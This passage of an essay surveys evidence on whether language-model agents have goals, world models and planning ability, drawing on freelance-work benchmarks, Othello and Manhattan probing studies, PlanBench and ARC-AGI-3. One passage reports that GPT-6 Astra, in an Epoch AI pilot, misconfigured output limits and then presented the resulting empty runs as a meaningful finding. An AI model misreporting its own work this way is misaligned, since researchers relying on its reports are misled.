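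Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high despite these disruptions. Most models did worse when they had to gather information. Measurements were noisy, and the instructions explained that repeating them would help. But every model measured each block fewer times when it was building a tower than when measuring was its only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

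These results support part of the critics' prediction, since most of the models did not fully use their abilities. But some models kept to the task much better than others, and a lack of goals of their own, in Jaeger's sense, cannot explain the difference because none of them had such goals. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and current agents keep to a task for much longer.

Consistent preferences would be another sign of stable goals. If a model prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A, no ranking of outcomes can explain its choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and others asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better than smaller models' choices did. This counts against the idea that a model's answers are a jumble of opinions from the people who wrote its training text. However,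 the choices were hypothetical, and a model can rank outcomes consistently without acting on the ranking during a long task.

### Forming subgoals nobody specified

Even stacking blocks requires subgoals. Everitt and colleagues found that models nearly always identified the need to measure the blocks before choosing which to stack. Some needed a hint that the first arrangement they came up with might not be the best.

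By late 2026, models managed much longer chains of subgoals. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for computer checking in 30 hours. A published proof leaves out many small steps, and whoever formalizes it must find them and decide what to prove first. The models also designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

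A critic can reply that the theorem was a precise goal and that a computer could report every mistake. Models do choose subgoals less well without such help. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models work from their research organization, Epoch AI. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. GPT-6 Astra could plainly form subgoals, since it had set up an experiment, but it missed an important one. A careful researcher would have stopped to find out why so many runs had failed.

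### Ill-defined work and the Remote Labor Index

The best evidence on ill-defined work comes from real commissions. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought examples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and removed unsuitable ones, leaving 240 in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some had taken over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

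Each project consists of a written brief, any files needed for the job, and the work the professional delivered. An agent gets the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. In the original tests, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The projects are therefore ill-defined, because nobody can fully write down what counts as good work.

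In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of the 240. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, equivalent to 99 projects.

Some of the improvement came from better scaffolds and more money. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out ($150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models). This support matters when measuring what the network alone can do, but it matters less when forecasting, because employers will also use scaffolds and spend money.

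The success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% over those thirteen months, although no model acquired a body or a stake in its own survival. Lacking these things therefore cannot be what kept the rate at 2.5%, but it could still limit the rate at some level above 41.3%.

### What the remaining failures look like

Many failures in 2025 were crude. Evaluators found 35.7% of the agents' work incomplete and 17.6% affected by corrupted files. The failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

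By July 2026 the mistakes were often harder to spot. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring around a different stone much better than earlier models had, but up close the prongs were too crude for professional work. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to deliver an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures.

AI judges passed too much work of this kind. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human judges. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. This is partly because a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and agents are still weak at using such programs.

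Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still sees important gaps, but says they are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average, so a person would still have had to correct the work. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of the house style, it included too much information, whereas a human designer made a simple chart. A month later, Epoch AI tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2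 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they did not meet the standard for employees either.

A critic could say that a system to which nothing matters will be careless about prongs and cluttered charts. Poor training could also explain the carelessness, because developers find it hard to train models on work that no program can reliably score. Both explanations fit the failures so far, but better training should fix the carelessness only if poor training caused it.

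### The critics' best answer

Critics can accept all these results and reply that people still set the goals. Someone chose the theorem, wrote the brief and decided the ring needed a new stone. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, turns this into a claim about capability. He argues that current agents can mostly work out what to do once somebody gives them a task, but are poor at deciding whether anything needs doing. He imagines a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from a system at work, several family messages about a school event, and a health alert because its user has not moved for hours. The warning should come first, unless one of the messages says a child is on the way to hospital. An assistant could understand all of these notifications and still interrupt at the wrong moment, or about the wrong thing.

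Ferreira has no experiments showing how badly current agents set their own goals, but a test that assigns the task cannot show that they do it well. Even in the games of ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the goal, the designers set that goal. However, Ferreira classifies an agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority to direct it, even if its goals first came from outside.

The choice of test projects also favours well-specified work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the work succeeds, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also checked that each brief was complete, and went back to the freelancers when something was missing. Finding out what the client wants can be the hardest part of ordinary freelance work, and people had already done that for these projects. The index is therefore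 good evidence about unwritten standards of quality, but weak evidence about Jaeger's ill-defined problems, where the agent must first work out what the problem is.

A difference in kind might appear only over longer periods. Someone who cares about a project may notice after six months that it no longer makes sense, while an agent might carry on with it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index does not fall as the time a professional needed rises, which counts against the idea that agents fail whenever a job is long. But an illustration that takes a person 100 hours may need only patience, and the client's wishes don't change during the work, so the finding shows little about how agents would handle a year of changing circumstances.

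This last reply can also become impossible to disprove. If agents succeed over a month, a critic can say that the difference takes a year to appear, and if they succeed over a year, that it takes ten. To make a prediction, the critic has to say how long the task must be and what will go wrong.

### Defining agency by internal mechanism

Some researchers think behaviour is the wrong place to look for agency. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour alone cannot distinguish an agent from a good imitation of one. Behaviour can also conceal an ability, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards.

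They sort systems by how they turn an input I into a response R, where ε is random noise:

Class I: R = α · I + ε
Class II: R = T(I) + ε

A Class I system passes on its input unchanged, except perhaps in strength. A Class II system transforms its input by a fixed rule T, which may lose information. In a Class III system, T changes because of what the system has done before. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not sufficient. The material doesn't matter, so a computer could qualify, just as a brain could.

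Which class a language model belongs to depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, and Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that such boundaries are often unclear. The model's weights are frozen, so the same text always produces the same probabilities for the next token, which suggests Class II. But if we count only the newest message as input, the model's response also depends on what it wrote earlier in the conversation, which looks more like Class III. An agent that writes itself new instructions and follows them the next day fits Class III even better.

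The classes are also a poor guide to performance. A network with two weights that adjusts its forecast after every parcel delivery seems to meet the condition for Class III, though it can do almost nothing. A network with frozen weights may fail the condition even if it formalizes a famous proof.

Looking inside a system can still help predict its behaviour. An agent that has learned a route to a goal by habit may behave just like one that tracks the goal's location, until the goal moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore examines what an agent's internal states represent, as well as how it behaves when its surroundings are altered and when its tasks have several goals.

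### What would settle the capability claim

One useful experiment would be to give agents and human freelancers the same projects, with briefs ranging from a full page to a single sentence, and let them ask the client questions. Everyone would presumably do worse with shorter briefs, but the critics would be right that ill-defined work is a separate obstacle if new models caught up with people on the full-page briefs and stayed far behind on the single-sentence ones, and wrong if the gap closed on both.

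A longer experiment could put agents in charge of small shops for a year, with staff who carry out requests but never volunteer advice. Human managers would run similar shops with the same budget. Researchers could record how often each manager noticed a problem that nobody had raised, or dropped a plan that had stopped making sense. If the agents did as well as the people, it would be hard to argue that this kind of work requires goals of one's own. If they kept failing in the same way while improving at shorter tasks, the critics' premise would gain support, though researchers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as poor memory.

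Neither experiment could settle the constitutive claim. If an agent ran its shop perfectly for ten years, Jaeger could still say that it was acting for the owner and had nothing at stake itself. Kagan and colleagues' definition is easier to apply, because an experiment could show whether a system's rules change with its own activity. But the experiment could not show that agency requires such changes. People have to decide that on other grounds, such as whom they want to hold responsible when the shop sells something dangerous.

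## Does training produce the missing property without its being built in?

An agent that ran a shop for a year would have to predict the effects of its own actions, such as whether a higher price would drive customers away. Language models have no built-in component for this, so they have to learn to do it during training. Critics who say that language models lack a world model, grounding or the ability to plan are therefore making a claim about what training produces, and examining the design alone cannot settle it.

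### Why prediction might create what nobody designed

Suppose a story reads: "Ann left the parcel in Leeds and took the train home to York. Next morning a thief stole the parcel from a doorstep in". A network that keeps track of the parcel will give "Leeds" a high probability, while one that repeats the last city mentioned will favour "York". Training makes the right word more probable, so it rewards keeping track only if the text contains enough stories in which the two methods give different answers. If the parcel were nearly always in the last city mentioned, repeating that city would predict almost as well and be easier to learn.

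Researchers often train a probe to find out which method a network has learned. A probe is a small separate classifier that predicts a fact, such as the parcel's location, from the numbers inside the network. If the probe is right about new stories, the numbers contain that information, though the network may never use it. Researchers can check whether it does by changing the numbers to stand for a different city and seeing whether the predicted word changes to match. They can also test the unmodified network in conditions unlike its training, where a shortcut should fail.

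### The Othello network

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games. The training data did not include the board, the rules or any statement of which squares were next to each other. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

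Memorizing games could not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The network still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it had not seen.

The researchers then looked for the Othello board inside the network. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares, while probes of an untrained network misclassified about a quarter. When they changed the colour of one disc in the network's internal board, its predictions changed to match the new position, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game could produce. The network is a small counterexample to Ma and Narayanan's claim that a program that only manipulates symbols, without acting and seeing the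 results, could not generalize beyond its training.

Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's internal numbers, had misread more than 20% of the squares. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Simple probes work well when they are trained to detect that, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that a network lacks something.

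The Othello experiments do not settle LeCun's complaint, because "world model" has two meanings. *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that people who study the insides of networks usually mean a representation of the current state, whereas reinforcement learning researchers mean a model that predicts what will happen next. To keep its board up to date, the Othello network has to compute which discs each move flips. But the experiments do not show that it predicts the results of several possible moves and compares them before choosing one, which is what LeCun wants.

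### Good directions from a bad map

A program can also make legal moves with almost no information about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues for stricter tests, using the example of a game in which players take turns dropping discs into a frame until it is full. The frame has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, without checking whether it is full, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

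Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it gave for new journeys were the shortest possible. But if two routes lead to the same corner and the taxi has the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same onward directions after either. On this test, this network scored 0.10 out of 1. Another network, trained on routes that wandered at random, scored 0.50, and the map they reconstructed from its directions had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

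The network trained on shortest routes handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of its journeys that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

Transformer presents the Othello and Manhattan studies as mixed evidence about whether world models emerge. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) explain much of the conflict in *World Modeling in Transformers*, a later examination of the Manhattan networks. They found a highly accurate map inside the network trained on random wandering. They could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections. They also edited the network's record of the taxi's position to place it at a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the right turn for the new position. When they inserted random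 intersections instead, it did so in 8%.

So this network had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When a long journey is still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training, the pattern for the true position weakens and another can replace it. The network may then choose a turn that exists at the other intersection but not at the true one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so losing track of its position may not be the network's only problem.

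The shortest-route network had a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify its position with the same accuracy at only 12.7% of intersections. But it had something like a compass that gave the direction of the destination, and this apparently helped it enough on ordinary journeys.

The training data seem to have made most of the difference. A third network, as large as the one trained on wandering routes but trained on nearly shortest ones, reached only 17.1%. Someone who always takes the best route seldom learns about the other streets. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed. However, the championship network had also seen far fewer games. If this carries over to language models, practice that includes mistakes and their consequences should produce better world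 models than polished examples do. Reinforcement learning provides some such practice.

### A proof about general agents

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by responding to what it senses, without any internal model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently general agent must have an internal model of the world.

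They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see the current state. The agent has at least two possible actions and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action in a given state leads to a given result never changes. The agent does not act at random. It can pursue goals with up to n subgoals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A world model here means a good estimate of the probability of each result of each action.

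The proof recovers a world model from an agent's choices between goals, without looking inside the agent. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door 100 times, and we don't know how likely the door is to open on each push. We let the robot choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. Each goal starts with a different action, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. When r is small, a competent robot chooses "more than r". As we raise r, it eventually switches to "at most r". If it switches when r is about 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives us the whole world model.

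For an agent that is less than perfect, the error in the estimate p̂ is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a result that happens half the time and an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true value if the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, and within 0.01 if it can handle goals with 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

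An agent that optimizes only for the next moment needs no such model. It has to identify which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues proved that one cannot recover the probabilities from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main theorem to agents that act partly at random and to partially observed environments.

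The theorem supports LeCun's claim that general agency requires a world model, but it also means that an agent can have one without a component built for the purpose. It does not show that training will ever produce a general agent, and it assumes a demanding level of competence. An agent that always bets well on how often a door will open must already have that information in some form, so the proof shows what the assumption implies more than how agents learn. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent need not use the model to plan.

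### Colours, smells and movements

Text contains a lot of information about the senses. Li and colleagues describe work by Mostafa Abdou and others, who found that the early language model BERT represents colours in a way that corresponds to the three-dimensional space scientists use to describe them. Vafa and colleagues mention experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which larger language models could connect words such as "north" to positions on a grid, including grids with new layouts. People write that orange is a reddish yellow and that Scotland is north of England, and a network can learn a good deal of structure from many such remarks.

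Models learn other sensory information poorly. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 words. The ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or abstract a word is, as well as how strongly people experience the thing through sight, smell or another sense, and which parts of the body they use to interact with it. The models agreed well with people on the ratings that involved neither senses nor movement, less well on the sensory ones, and least on those about movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on ratings related to vision. The images are the natural explanation, although the models also differed in other ways.

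These results fit a weaker version of Harnad's view that some meaning has to come through the senses. Grounding comes in degrees, with text supplying some of it and images supplying more. The results are less informative about behaviour, because a model can misjudge how strongly people associate ladders with using their feet and still give sound advice on how to climb one. The gap in movement ratings matters more for a robot that has to climb the ladder.

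### Stacking blocks under other names

Planning is easier to test, because a computer can check whether a plan works. *PlanBench* (2022), from Kambhampati's group, introduced the standard test for language models. Many of its problems involve rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. A disguised version of these problems replaces the words with unrelated ones, so that picking up a block becomes "attack". A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions. A system that relies on familiar phrases should do much worse on the disguised one, so the comparison also tests systematic generalization, the use of known rules in new combinations.

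Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 35% of the ordinary problems and only 1 of the 600 disguised ones. Telling it what the disguised words meant raised its score only to 10%. These results seemed to support the critics, but OpenAI's later model o1-preview, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview also solved 94% of ordinary delivery problems and 52% of disguised ones.

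The new ability was fragile. o1-preview's score fell to 24% on 110 larger problems that each needed at least 20 steps, even with ordinary names. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 100 problems that had no solution. It recognized that 27 were unsolvable and wrote a full plan, necessarily wrong, for 54 others.

Later models have done much better. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the disguised block problems without help from a planning program. GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. It also averaged 28% on the four kinds of PlanBench problem they used, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. This is more likely due to a difference in how much the models reasoned before answering than to a real decline in ability.

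PlanBench no longer distinguishes the best models because its standard block-stacking problems, which have at most five blocks, are too easy. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote new problems of eight kinds, some with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. Without tools, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems with ordinary names, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner, given half an hour per problem, solved 234.

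| System | Test | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | PlanBench | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | PlanBench | 98% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | PlanBench | not reported | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | Corrêa and colleagues | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Corrêa and colleagues | 47% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Corrêa and colleagues | 76% | 69% |
| Best conventional planner | Corrêa and colleagues | 64% | 64% |

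Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognized the block problems despite the disguise, so it may have drawn on methods it remembered. But it never recognized four other kinds of problem, and disguising those lowered its total on them only from 141 to 134. This is strong evidence that it can apply rules to symbols that mean nothing to it. It used far more computation than the planner, which ran on a single processor core.

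Weaker models still do worse when familiar names are replaced. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, on the same 40 block problems with more and more of the names replaced. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40% with all of them replaced. The sample is small, but the difficulty of the problems cannot explain the drop, because only the names changed and the shortest solutions stayed the same. People would probably find the disguised problems harder too, so some loss is compatible with a real ability to plan.

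### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzles in increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15. The models solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a way that generalizes.

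In a reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen objected that the models had to write out every move. Several models nearly always succeeded when asked instead for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in that puzzle is easy to work out. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them.

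Lawsen's tests were preliminary, and a program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so a model could write one from memory. The Apple researchers also had a good reply to the criticism that long answers failed because models choose each token partly at random. When they removed the randomness from one model, DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy collapsed at 8 disks. With randomness, it had solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles. They also pointed to failures on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves and a checker-jumping puzzle that takes 24. Neither answer length nor the impossible puzzles can explain those failures.

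So the models of early 2025 had a real weakness, but the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi exaggerated it. La Malfa and colleagues later found that GPT-5-mini, without a planner, solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi problems they gave it. They also tested models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with corridors 90 to 100 squares long. GPT-5 solved 34% of these puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash solved 76%. Long corridors require little cleverness but a lot of careful counting. Some models that solve much harder planning problems still lose count.

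### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon measures planning less directly but on more realistic work. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of finishing. METR's original estimates were about 5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. If lasting errors occur at a constant rate, as in LeCun's formula, these horizons imply error rates of about 13% and 0.5% per minute of human work.

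Something that prevents or repairs errors must therefore have improved about 25-fold, but the time horizon does not show what improved. A better internal model of the task would have this effect, but so would more careful checking. An agent with a mediocre world model could complete long tasks if it observed the real world often enough.

### Telling the cases apart

When a critic says that a system lacks some property, training may have produced the property, produced it unreliably, or not produced it, with its absence doing no harm. A single performance test can give the same score in all three cases, as nearly happened when the Manhattan networks were tested on ordinary journeys. Using several tests together can distinguish the three cases.

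| What training produced | Reading and changing the internal state | Unfamiliar conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, reliably used | Probes work, and behaviour follows the changes | Performance holds | Othello network trained on random games |
| The property, but patchy | Probes mostly work, and strengthening the right signal reduces errors | Performance drops | Manhattan network trained on random wandering |
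| Little of the property, without harm to the usual task | Probes mostly fail, and changes have little effect | Performance may collapse | Manhattan network trained on shortest routes |

A collapse in unfamiliar conditions matters only if the job includes them. A taxi driver will meet detours, so the shortest-route network lacks something that driving requires. If a network without a map could handle every detour, the critic would be wrong that the job requires a map.

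Nobody has run all these tests together on a leading agent doing ordinary work. Researchers could start with an open model and a simulated warehouse, where the agent moves parcels for several hundred steps with the names disguised. Halfway through, they would change a rule, for example by letting each shelf hold only one parcel. For part of the task, the agent would get no reports from the warehouse and could keep no notes, so that it couldn't rely on the scaffold for memory. The researchers would read the parcels' positions from inside the network, change some of them there, and check whether the agent's next actions matched the changed positions.

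If the agent made mistakes while its internal positions were correct, it would have a good model but use it badly, and more practice might fix that. If the positions were wrong from the start, that would support the critics who want a separate world model. If the agent failed only when it got no reports, the failure would matter little to an employer whose warehouse has working scanners.

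## Can the missing property be added to existing systems?

If training does not give a language model some property, developers may be able to add it by changing the network, the scaffold or the data. They have tried adding recurrence, symbols, lasting memory and bodies. Several results come from the same set of games, which makes the additions easier to compare.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games, in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games don't explain what the keys do or how to win. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze in which the player must disarm turrets on the way to a goal, and a game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. The player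 needs these ghosts to hold switches open. The games wait for the player to act, so quick reflexes don't help.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a good human player took h actions on a level at first sight and the AI takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1 for an AI that beats the human. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, so an AI can complete some levels and still score close to zero.

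At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Google's best model scored 0.4% and OpenAI's 0.2%. The paper gives the human score as 100%, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

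### Recurrence by writing and rereading

A chain of thought gives a transformer a loop, because at each step the network reads the results it has already written. For example, if people in numbered rooms keep swapping places, the model can write out the new arrangement after each swap. Each step then only has to apply one swap to the last arrangement, which a fixed number of layers can do, and the model can take as many steps as there are swaps.

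Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer using this method can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of rules. For each of the machine's steps, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. To work out the next step, the transformer must find which symbol is now under the head. It can add up the recorded moves to get the head's position, then use attention to look up what the machine last wrote there. This takes the same number of layers however long the computation has been running.

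If the transformer may write a number of tokens polynomial in the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Tracking swaps is one of these problems, so the fixed-depth limit no longer applies. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A real model also makes mistakes, and a long chain of thought takes time and money.

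Other designs loop inside the network, feeding the numbers from a later layer back into an earlier one without first turning them into a token. This loop can pass on much more information at each step, because the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has only about 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a separate working state, and improves both by running the same small network repeatedly. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, two older sets of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Those scores are high for such a small network, though Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it specifically for puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, a general model, scored 98.5%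 and 95.8% on the same sets in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Internal loops also have drawbacks. They reduce the parallelism that made transformers efficient to train, and people cannot read their intermediate steps the way they can read a chain of thought.

### Symbols that the model writes for itself

Gary Marcus recommends neurosymbolic systems, whose weakness was that people had to write the rules. A current agent can write the rules itself, as a short program that its scaffold runs exactly as written.

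Fox and colleagues measured how much this helps on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. They gave GPT-5.5 a complete log of its moves and observations, and varied the tools it could use.

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading the log | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Python made the largest difference. The gain from writing and editing files is small enough to be chance, since the last score has a margin of error of 3.5 points.

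In one maze, the player moves two blocks at once. The agent wrote a program containing the game's rules and had it search the possible pairs of positions for a route, though nobody had told the agent to build a model of the game. Some routes took more than 50 moves. The agent scored 100% in all five attempts, while the same model with coding tools but no log averaged 34.2%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built their whole method on this. Their scaffold, Schema, has a language model write code for a function that takes the current grid and an action and predicts the next grid. The model checks the function against past moves and then plans with it. The function is a world model by LeCun's definition. Schema scored 99% on the public games without any change to the weights, though that figure is slightly inflated because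 when one model scored below 80% on a game, a stronger model played it again and Zeng and colleagues kept the better result.

Proof checkers such as Lean do a similar job in mathematics by rejecting a wrong guess immediately, so the model can try something else. Kambhampati recommended dividing the work of planning between a model and a checker in the same way, and the proofs of 2026 show how well this can work.

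A program applies its rules exactly, but the model still has to choose the right rules. If the model misunderstands a game, its program will find a plan that works perfectly under the wrong rules. The agents in these experiments could catch such errors by replaying their recorded moves and comparing the results with the program's predictions. Work such as planning a wedding leaves no such record for testing a program.

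### Notes, logs and changes to the weights

The simplest way for an agent to remember its work is to leave everything in the context window. But models tend to do worse as the window fills up, and a single ARC-AGI-3 game can produce a log of more than 320,000 lines. Notes take up less room, but the agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. Retrieval keeps the full text outside the window and fetches passages as needed, often by searching for text with a similar meaning. A search for "late payment" would probably find a complaint about an overdue invoice, but it could miss the email in which the client explained that their bank had closed the account.

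Fox and colleagues' scaffold, PRO-LONG, writes everything to a log and lets the agent search it with code. On the ARC-AGI-3 public games, coding agents scored an average of 18 points more with the log than the same agents did without it. The agent didn't need much of the log in its context window at once. When Fox and colleagues cut GPT-5.5's context window limit from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, its score fell without the log but not with it.

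They also tested whether an agent can learn from one game to the next. The agent played five games of NetHack in a row and kept its log throughout. NetHack is a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single game can take more than 10,000 actions. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got that far would win. The log gave the agent only a modest advantage in the first game, but over five games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

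Some of this growing advantage must come from remembering earlier games. But all five games used the same random seed, which fixes how the game generates its dungeon, so the agent may have learned where things were more than how to play. Learning where things are is useful, as it is for a new employee, but the experiment cannot separate it from getting better at the task itself, which is harder.

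Changing the weights might store skills as well as facts. In test-time training, a system takes the few examples in a puzzle, makes more by rotating or recolouring them, trains on these briefly and then answers. A system using this method scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in 2024. However, the weight changes help with only that puzzle, and systems usually discard them afterwards.

A developer who wanted each customer's agent to keep what it learned could train a small adapter and leave the main network alone. If W is a table of weights, the adapted version is

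W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. For a W of 8,000 by 8,000, there are 64 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain only 128,000 numbers between them, or 0.2% as many, so storing a separate adapter for every customer would be affordable. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that adapters damage a model's old skills less than full retraining does, but that the model also learns less.

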